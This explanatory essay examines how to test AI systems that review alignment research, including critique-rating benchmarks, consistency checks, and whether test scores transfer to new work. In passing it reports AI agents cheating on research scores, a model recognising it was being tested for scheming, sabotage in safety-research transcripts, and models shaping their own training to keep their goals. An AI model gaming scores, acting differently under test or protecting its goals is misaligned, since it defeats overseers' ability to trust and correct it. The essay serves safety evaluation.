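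Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise. If all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and the argument depends on it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques open with almost the same sentence and reach the same verdict, that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", so a test that scored only the verdict would rate them equally. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. In its explanation, it described the first premise as a statement about a belief, but then counted the content of that belief as a moral premise. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model settles on a wrong answer without much reasoning. Showing a model some rated examples first prevented only some of these failures.

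### Scoring a model's ratings

The 2025 paper's main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the model ranks a pair in the opposite order from the expert, the penalty is the gap between the expert's two ratings. If the model rates the two equally, the penalty is half that gap, and if it matches the expert's order, the penalty is zero. The measure averages the penalties over all pairs for a position, and then over positions.

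Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0, 0.3 and 1, and a model rates them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | wrong | 0.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | right | 0 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | right | 0 |
| | | **Average** | **0.1** |

The model got one of the three pairs wrong, but its error is only 0.1 because the expert saw a fairly small difference between those two critiques. Confusing the worst critique with the best would have produced a much larger error. This weighting makes sense because a narrow preference may be little more than noise in the expert's rating.

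Interpreting an error of 0.1 requires knowing the error from guessing. In this example, a model that ordered the critiques at random would average 0.33. Across the whole dataset, random ratings scored 0.173, because many positions have only critiques of similar quality. The best model in the 2025 paper, GPT-5, scored 0.080, a little under half the error from guessing. Extended reasoning made little difference to most models. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train it mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

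The measure ignores absolute ratings. A model that gave the three critiques 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would have no error, even though it had rated a worthless one highly. A safety team that will delay a release over a serious objection needs the reviewer's estimate of how serious it is, so the team should also check the ratings themselves. Absolute ratings were a real weakness in 2025, when only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3.

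### How closely the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 edition and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later release. A model might therefore score well by sharing Cooper's taste.

The researchers' main reply is that other experts agree with Cooper more closely than models do. Caspar Oesterheld independently rated 209 of the same critiques. The paper's second measure combines the difference in overall ratings with differences on the other dimensions. On this measure, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. Two other raters, who each rated over 100 critiques, were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

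A more thorough test used 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5 differed from it by 0.169. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each rater's own final ratings count towards the average.

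Many of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced the vast majority of them to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This supports the thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but the test can't show how much easier they are because it did not measure how far the same raters would have disagreed about the conclusions.

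The thesis is weakest for arguments that rest on an intuition. One position holds that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. A critique of this position is that it seems odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts gave the critique overall ratings between 0.35 and 0.78, and discussion did not resolve their disagreement. Anyone who finds the comparison compelling probably already doubts the position, so rating the critique comes close to taking a side.

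The evidence on context is mostly indirect. In one example, the position is that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. That view is intuitive but has well-known problems, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give them. Cooper and colleagues take such cases as a sign that more context would help. A direct test would have experts rate the same critiques with and without the background, and compare how much they disagree.

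Careful rating also matters, even for an expert. Cooper's first ratings in the 52-critique test differed from the final average by 0.123. Before any discussion, Cooper rechecked most of them, which cut the difference to 0.077. A model's score against unchecked ratings would therefore partly reflect the expert's slips.

In the wider dataset, Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This is an efficient way to catch slips, but it would miss errors that Cooper and the models shared. The corrected ratings may therefore lean slightly towards the models' views.

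A mistake that all the experts share is harder to deal with. Discussion would not expose it, and a reviewer that avoided it would lose marks for being right. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters also wrote the paper, so ratings from philosophers unconnected to them, especially ones who disagree with them, would be a useful check. A further issue is whether expert judgement is sound on alignment questions in particular.

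### Style cues and a trained judge

A model could also agree with the experts without following the arguments. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by recognising who wrote each critique. The raters were not told this but could often guess, so style may have influenced them too.

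A later experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the expert ratings. The model rated each critique from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, and training moved its ratings towards the experts'. On critiques held out of training, the fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the gain came from spotting weak critiques. One held-out set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none that high. The original model may have mistaken fluency for quality, though the way the critiques were selected could explain part of the difference between model-written and human-written ones. The researchers had used model judges to help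 choose many of the model-written critiques, which would favour critiques that such judges overrate.

The researchers had the trained judge rate reworded versions of the critiques to test whether it had merely learned to distrust a certain style. It kept its advantage over the original model. With Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original on two of the five ways of dividing the data. Longer training greatly improved the Mandarin results on one division, but the shorter training had already helped there, so this doesn't show that longer training would fix the two failures.

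The rewording test rules out reliance on exact phrases. But some cues, such as whether a critique gives a concrete example, survive both rewording and translation, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge could be relying on such cues. Pairs like the two is/ought critiques would be a better test, since the critiques in each pair have the same style and verdict and differ only in whether the objection is right.

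With longer training on just 262 critiques, the ranking error on one held-out set fell from 0.111 to 0.053. This is encouraging because few teams could collect thousands of expert ratings. However, the same small group of experts supplied both the training and the test ratings, so the judge may have learned what these experts like rather than how to reason better about arguments. The researchers also expect problems if developers use such a judge to train other models, because those models could learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of arguing better.

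### Checking consistency without experts

Some errors show up without any expert ratings. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which Cooper and colleagues released with the larger LMCA in August 2026, tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. For example, the probability of A can't be lower than the probability of A and B together:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

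Suppose one instance of a model gives a 30% probability that a future AI system will have goals its developers did not intend, and another instance gives a 40% probability that the system will have such goals and the developers will notice. At least one answer must be wrong, whatever the truth about future AI systems. The tester doesn't know which, but has good grounds not to rely on the model's reasoning about this topic.

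Language models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some about preferences instead of probabilities. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards a model's score.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) offers evidence that inconsistency is a useful warning. It tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which says that

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

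If B is 50% likely, and A is 80% likely with B and 20% likely without it, then A must be 50% likely. If a model gives these figures but also puts A at 70%, its estimates are incoherent. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and was a sign that the estimates were inaccurate. It was unrelated to how long the models reasoned, so letting a reviewer reason for longer may not remove it.

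Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that answered 50% to every question would never rate "A and B" as more likely than A, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation would always add up to 100%. A model with a coherent but false theory of how AI systems behave would also pass.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that training can improve consistency without improving judgement. They had a small Gemma-4 model write eight competing arguments about each of 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded those it judged better. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

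On separate tests, the model became more consistent but no better at moral judgement.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the order of the options is reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A tester who only reversed the order of the options would have recorded a large improvement. The consistency did not carry over to judging arguments either. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%. Testers should therefore measure an AI reviewer's consistency on reviewing tasks.

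The experiment also counts somewhat against the thesis that judging arguments well leads to better conclusions. Before training, the model agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of the pairs where its preference did not depend on their order. Yet rewarding the arguments it preferred did not improve its moral judgement. But the experiment used only one small model, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version once. Their human ratings came from crowd workers, who may have valued different qualities than the LMCA experts did.

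### Scores and ceilings in August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and the decision theory benchmark DTBench (20%). A score of zero corresponds to random guessing. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

The LMCA part of the index no longer uses the ranking error. Epoch AI describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The score can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, and it still doesn't penalise a model that rates every critique 0.2 too high.

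Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. From the agreement between experts, Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would score about 85. They put the ceilings of the other two tests at or very near 100, so the ceiling of the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

If the estimate of 85 is right, a model scoring 95 on LMCA would probably have learned the raters' habits as well as the merits of the arguments. A team choosing a reviewer should look at the LMCA score separately, because a model can earn the ACCoRD points by being consistently wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, included LMCA in its preliminary assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

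Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. Noise in the expert ratings would then hide most further progress, and testers would need harder arguments and more carefully checked ratings to tell the best models apart.

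## Judging whether the score extends to novel alignment questions

A team that trusts an AI reviewer on new alignment work because of its test score is relying on this argument:

1. The reviewer finds a share *r* of the flaws in the test.
2. Flaws in new alignment work are about as detectable to the reviewer as the flaws in the test.
3. So the reviewer finds about *r* of the flaws in new alignment work.

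A well-run test supports premise 1 to within a known margin, but premise 2 needs separate evidence. Review systems have done worse on errors in withdrawn papers than on planted contradictions, and the papers' own authors had identified those errors.

Premise 2 may also hold for some flaws and fail for others. Suppose a share *u* of the flaws in new work belong to kinds that the test did not cover, and the reviewer finds a share *s* of these. Its overall detection rate is then

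(1 − *u*) × *r* + *u* × *s*.

Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of familiar flaws (*r*) and 10% of flaws of new kinds (*s*). It then finds 58% of all flaws if the share that are of new kinds (*u*) is a fifth, 40% if it is half, and 22% if it is four-fifths. Nobody has measured *u* or *s* for alignment research, and to measure *u*, someone would first have to find the unfamiliar flaws.

The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. A team that would accept a reviewer that finds 40% of flaws can tolerate a considerable drop from a test score of 70%. The main disagreement is about how large the drop could be and whether any test can bound it.

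### Why flaws in alignment work may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues make the most developed case against premise 2, although they discuss automated research in general rather than test scores. Their argument centres on fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise because people consistently misjudge the results. Some fuzzy tasks don't have this problem. For example, people reliably recognise buses in photographs, even though the criteria for doing so are hard to write down. Judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a far more capable one is much harder, and experts may all lean towards the same wrong answer.

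Planted flaws can imitate only clear cases of conclusions that go beyond their evidence. A tester can exaggerate a conclusion until every specialist rejects it. But if specialists systematically trust some kind of evidence too much, the tester probably does too, and will label papers that rely on it as sound.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. A reviewer validated against the judgement of physicists in 1880 would have lost marks for doubting it. Experiments and new theory eventually corrected the mistake. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe could deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

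The second difficulty is that, as mentioned earlier, training on human feedback tends to leave the errors that people miss. Testers can imitate this by showing flawed papers to human reviewers and keeping the papers that pass. As with the filters in FLAWS, the AI reviewer's score would then depend heavily on how strict the screening was. An AI reviewer could also be most useful on these errors if its blind spots differ from people's, but that is less likely if its developer trained it on the same kind of human feedback.

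AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, like the file name that revealed to a model that it was being tested for scheming. Bowkis and colleagues mention a subtler version. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small cues, so an experiment's wording might reveal its purpose in ways a human reviewer would never think to check. Testers can plant such a mistake once they have seen an example, but their list of mistakes will always lag behind the newest models. Here too an AI reviewer may have an advantage over people, because it may be familiar with mistakes that seem alien to them.

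The last difficulty, and the hardest to test for, is that solutions for very capable AI might rest on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow. A tester who doesn't understand an argument cannot know whether a change to it has broken anything. Formal proofs are a partial exception, because a program can confirm that an altered step no longer follows even if nobody understands the proof. People would still have to judge whether the theorem is relevant to safety.

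### A wrong conclusion from ten sound papers

The flaws discussed so far have each been inside a single piece of work, but a decision to deploy a model will usually draw on many results. The programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their force as evidence at once.

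A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper reports one test.

- A model that isn't scheming passes each test with 80% probability.
- If the shared theory is right, a scheming model passes each test with 40% probability.
- If the theory is wrong, the tests can't tell the difference, and a scheming model also passes with 80% probability.
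- The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the tests are otherwise independent.

Each paper can allow for all of this correctly. It will report that a scheming model passes its test with a probability of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%. Now suppose the model passes all ten tests, and the team combines the papers as if they were independent. The odds that it is scheming come out as

(0.44 ÷ 0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 1 to 395,

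or a probability of about 0.25%.

But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten. The probability that a scheming model passes them all is therefore

0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%,

while a model that isn't scheming passes them all with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The odds are about 1 to 10, and the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than thirty times the team's figure. Further tests based on the same theory can never bring it below 1 in 11.

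None of the ten papers contains a mistake; the error is only in the document that combines them. An AI reviewer that reads the papers one at a time should report no serious flaw in any of them, and it would miss the error even if it had a perfect score on planted flaws, so a test has to include the document that combines them.

Testers can plant this kind of flaw too. They could give the reviewer the ten papers with an assessment that treats them as independent, then, in a separate session, give it the same papers with an assessment that allows for the shared theory. A reviewer that understands the problem should object only to the first assessment. This is a fair test of obvious dependence, where every paper states the assumption.

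Other dependence is much harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated. Suppose one safety method fails if a first coin lands heads, another fails if a second coin lands heads, and a third fails if the two coins match. Any two of the methods fail together a quarter of the time, as independent methods would. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent methods would. A reviewer that only compared the methods in pairs would miss this dependence.

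The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training to protect its goals, every paper that assumed models could not do this becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the links easier to follow, but the team would have to trust whoever chose the papers, and that may well be an AI agent.

### When the work adapts to the reviewer

Premise 2 also assumes that the work stays much the same once the reviewer is in use. Some authors will revise and resubmit until the reviewer has no more objections. Many of their revisions will remove real flaws, but resubmission also gives flawed work more chances to pass review.

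Suppose a flawed paper has a 30% chance of passing each review, and the reviews are independent. It has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of failing five times in a row, so it passes within five tries 83% of the time. Take the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 300 of them flawed, and a reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. After one review each, 12.5% of the papers that pass are flawed. If every author can try five times, nearly all 700 sound papers pass, along with about 250 flawed ones, so 26% of the papers that pass are flawed. The figure was 30% before any review, so a pass is now almost no evidence that a paper is sound, even if no author meant to deceive anyone.

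Reviews of the same paper are rarely independent. If a reviewer always catches the same flaws, resubmitting an unchanged paper achieves nothing. Litvak's repeated runs found no additional errors, which suggests that some reviewers are fairly consistent. But authors who learn from each review could do better than they would if the reviews were independent. A team can limit this advantage by keeping every review of a paper and judging the paper on all of them.

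A similar bias arises when someone picks the best of many results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), studied AI agents that looked for ways to reduce problems such as deception in other models. They warn that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods are each measured with a standard error of 3 points, the one with the highest score will on average appear about 8 points better than it is.

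Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. This is reassuring, although the count covers only the cheating that their monitoring caught.

Reviewers' scores can also rise when the research has not improved. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that automated, largely stylistic rewriting raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a larger gain from revisions guided by an AI reviewer. The average score of 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the number scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to all 30. *AppliedScientist* treats this as a real improvement because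 a second AI reviewer's scores also rose.

The second reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Two AI reviewers may therefore reward the same features of a revised paper whether or not the research has improved. A tester could get better evidence by planting flaws in drafts, letting the authors revise in response to the AI reviewer, and counting the flaws that remain. If the reviewer's objections disappear faster than the flaws do, the revisions are making the reviews less informative.

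Over time, authors and reviewers can both change their habits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model this as a game. Authors choose between exploratory research and work aimed at acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and cheap signals of quality. If *y* is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals, the extra payoff from aiming at acceptance is

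*α* + *βy*.

Suppose *α* is −2 and *β* is 5. Researchers do better with exploratory research as long as fewer than 40% of reviews rely on superficial signals, and better with work aimed at acceptance above that. Reviewers face a similar threshold, because more papers aimed at acceptance increase their workload, which makes superficial signals more tempting. The community can therefore settle into either careful review of exploratory research or superficial review of work aimed at acceptance, depending on where it starts and how fast each group adjusts.

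Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers and don't claim to predict what any particular conference will do. But their model gives a reason to doubt old test results even if the reviewer hasn't changed. A detection rate measured before authors adapted to the reviewer may overstate how often it catches flaws in papers submitted a year later.

### What experiments and proofs can check

The case against premise 2 is stronger for some kinds of alignment work than for others. In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research includes threat models, overall strategies, and proposals for aligning systems that nobody can test yet.

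Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces deception or whether an interpretability tool predicts a model's behaviour, and competing interpretations of a result often lead to different predictions. People have a good record of evaluating such work, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where people have often failed to resolve disagreements.

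This distinction supports a narrower version of premise 2. A tester can plant a mismatched control group in an alignment experiment almost as easily as in any other machine learning experiment, and there is no obvious reason the reviewer should find it much harder to spot there. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that measurable alignment work has useful checks of its own. For each of the ten problems they studied, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

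Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even experimental work involves many judgements that are hard to check. An agent that searches a model for harmful behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the scenarios, and how to describe what it finds. Those choices affect what people can learn about alignment from the experiment. A reviewer might confirm every number in the write-up and still accept a test that measures the wrong thing.

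Both positions seem right, but about different claims in the same paper. Someone can check "The model lied in 3% of these scenarios" by repeating the experiment, while "The model is therefore honest enough to deploy" requires the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A planted-flaw score more plausibly extends to the first kind of claim, so an AI reviewer should report separate verdicts on the two.

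Carlsmith concedes that a safety case, the full argument that a model is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. The calculation with ten sound papers shows how that can go wrong. His reply therefore helps more with individual experiments than with the final decision.

He also argues that experimental research can improve the evaluation of conceptual work. If AI systems can do reliable experiments on a large scale, they can test many ways of supervising a reviewer and study how its performance on checkable questions carries over to others. This needn't be circular, because the experiments' measured outcomes don't depend on the reviewer's approval. But an experiment on transfer still needs some questions with known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can directly measure performance on a task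 that nobody can evaluate. The experiments could narrow the gap between the test and the real task, but the reviewer's performance on the real task would still have to be inferred.

### Evidence about how the work was done

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and a reviewer can do both. People judging a colleague's research usually have some evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. They can't assume this about an AI agent, but they can ask for records of its work.

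Such records can make audits much more accurate. Liu and colleagues cite an audit that checked two automated research systems for problems such as data leakage and choosing a metric after seeing the results. The auditor's accuracy rose from 53.7% with only the manuscript to 81.5% with the records of the research process. If half of the cases in the audit were flawed, 53.7% is barely better than guessing.

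The improvement makes sense, because some flaws don't show in the final text. If an agent ran an experiment twenty times and reported only the best result, the paper may be consistent, but the log will contain the other nineteen runs. Most of the tests described so far gave the reviewer only the manuscript, so they may underestimate how well it would do with full records, as long as it could find what it needed in them.

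More access doesn't solve every problem, though. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) looked at deliberate corruption. Human auditors rated a corrupted project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, where chance is 50%, and fully identified 17% of the corruptions. Claude Fable 5.1's figures were 73% and 32%, but the differences between the model and the people are uncertain.

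Records also can't settle questions of interpretation. A complete log will show that the authors tested a small model and generalised to a much larger one, but that is probably already clear from the paper. The reviewer still has to judge whether the generalisation is reasonable.

Carlsmith's distinction also applies to the reviewer. Its reviews are outputs, and even when nobody can check them, a team can study how the reviewer's behaviour changes as questions become harder to check. For example, the team can test whether the reviewer becomes less confident, or whether its verdicts start to depend on how authors phrase their claims. Such evidence would support premise 2 indirectly, provided the reviewer wasn't behaving differently because it recognised a test.

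### Failing an easy test

Even someone who rejects premise 2 has reason to run planted-flaw tests, because failing one can be strong evidence that a reviewer is inadequate. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a reviewer is good enough for alignment work. A good enough reviewer would pass a simple test, say, 98% of the time, and an inadequate one would pass half the time. If the reviewer fails, the chance that it is good enough falls from 50% to about 4%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 66%.

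| Test | Good enough reviewer passes | Inadequate reviewer passes | Chance it is good enough after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Demanding | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A pass is more valuable in the second row, where the test is demanding enough that few inadequate reviewers pass it, and the chance rises to 89%. All of these numbers are invented, and the most important one, how often an inadequate reviewer passes, is the hardest to know. If a reviewer can pass a test by comparing numbers between sections, many reviewers with poor judgement will pass it too.

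The asymmetry holds only if catching the simple flaw takes a skill that the real work also requires. A reviewer that misses an obviously overbroad conclusion probably can't be trusted to catch a subtle one. Missing a wrong page number is much weaker evidence against a reviewer, since it could be careless about references but good at judging experiments. A failure may also be the tester's fault, such as when the planted "flaw" was a defensible choice. A team should check for this before it rejects a reviewer over a few misses.

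### Tests that would bear on transfer

Premise 2 is a claim about detection across different kinds of work, so the most useful tests vary the work and measure how detection changes. In the simplest version, whoever writes the reviewer's prompt or trains the model sees examples of only some types of flaw, and the tester measures detection on the others. A list like Litvak's 62 categories could provide 31 for development and 31 for the test. It would be even better to have a separate team invent the test types without seeing the original list.

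If the reviewer finds 75% of the flaws from types it was tuned on and 70% of those from held-out types, that is evidence that its skill transfers to new types. A fall from 75% to 30% would suggest that the developers had only taught it to look for particular types of flaw. The held-out flaws might also just be harder to find, so the tester should run a second reviewer that was tuned on neither group and see whether its score drops by the same amount.

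To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the tester needs about 93 independent flaws in each group. The number of flaw types also matters, because detection rates have differed widely between types in most of the tests so far. A hundred flaws of two new types would therefore reveal little about how the reviewer would handle a third.

A second kind of test uses progressively harder flaws. One way to measure difficulty is to time how long specialists take to find each flaw without knowing where it is. The table gives invented results for two reviewers.

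| Time a specialist needs | Reviewer A finds | Reviewer B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 88% |
| 1 day | 72% | 35% |

Reviewer B would score higher than A on any test made up of the two easier levels. But A's detection rate declines steadily as the flaws get harder, which gives a team some basis for estimating how A would do on flaws that take a specialist a week to find. The team should write down its estimate before running the harder test. An accurate estimate would be evidence that the score extends to novel questions, while a sudden drop like B's would be strong evidence against it.

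Planted flaws have an advantage here because the tester can use flaws that no specialist finds unaided. The method works only where specialists can agree that a flaw is real once someone points it out.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to study hard questions, using tasks that only experts can judge. Suppose people with no training in alignment use the AI reviewer to assess alignment papers, and experts then grade their conclusions. These non-experts are in roughly the position that experts would be in when assessing more advanced research. It would be encouraging if the reviewer brought the non-experts' judgements close to the experts', but if it mainly made them more confident, it could do the same to experts later.

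The third test is to plant flaws in unpublished alignment work. A safety organisation has drafts, internal reports and finished experiments that no model has seen in training, and their authors can confirm that each flaw is serious. If the reviewer detects these flaws about as often as similar ones in public machine learning papers, the change of subject matters little. If its detection rate halves, the team still has a measured rate for the kind of work it cares about.

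Unpublished work also contains natural flaws with known answers, because researchers often find and correct mistakes in their own projects before publication. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using notes, code and intermediate documents from finished projects to test how well AI agents can continue the research. A tester could use the same material to recover earlier drafts and see whether the reviewer finds the mistakes that the researchers later corrected. Finding these mistakes would be closer to the real task than finding any that a tester could invent, although they would again be mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

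Testing a reviewer for errors in combining results requires test items that are groups of results. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether AI systems can make predictions about datasets of correlated events. The tester knows how often the events occurred together, so the correct way to combine them is known. A reviewer that regularly treats linked events as independent should not assess a safety case, however well it does on single papers. Good performance would be weaker evidence than poor performance, because the links in a safety case may be much less visible than those in a dataset.

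Finally, safety researchers could take part in blinded trials. Baumann and colleagues describe one at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, which randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. The senior researchers who assess the reviews don't know which group each reviewer was in. An alignment version could use new papers, some with planted flaws, to test whether the AI's help leads people to find more of the flaws or to stop looking once they have read its review.

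For the rest of each paper, experts could judge the criticisms one at a time, as the 45 scientists did in the study by Kim and colleagues, without knowing which came from a person. Kim and colleagues have built a benchmark that applies the scientists' criteria automatically. Using it would be much cheaper, but it would rely on the AI judgement that the trial is supposed to check.

A trial with several AI reviewers could directly test whether the score extends to new alignment papers. The team would rank the reviewers twice, once by their scores on planted flaws and once by the experts' blinded ratings of their criticisms of new papers. If the two rankings largely agree, the planted-flaw score is a useful guide to how well a reviewer criticizes new papers, but if they don't, it may only measure skill at the test. With ten reviewers, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically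 significant, so a small trial could easily miss a moderate correlation.

The experts' ratings can't reveal flaws that all of the experts overlook, and those are the flaws that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. Later research will expose some of them. If a team saves its AI reviewer's verdicts on new papers, it can check them as experiments settle the papers' claims, and count how many of the failed claims the reviewer had doubted.
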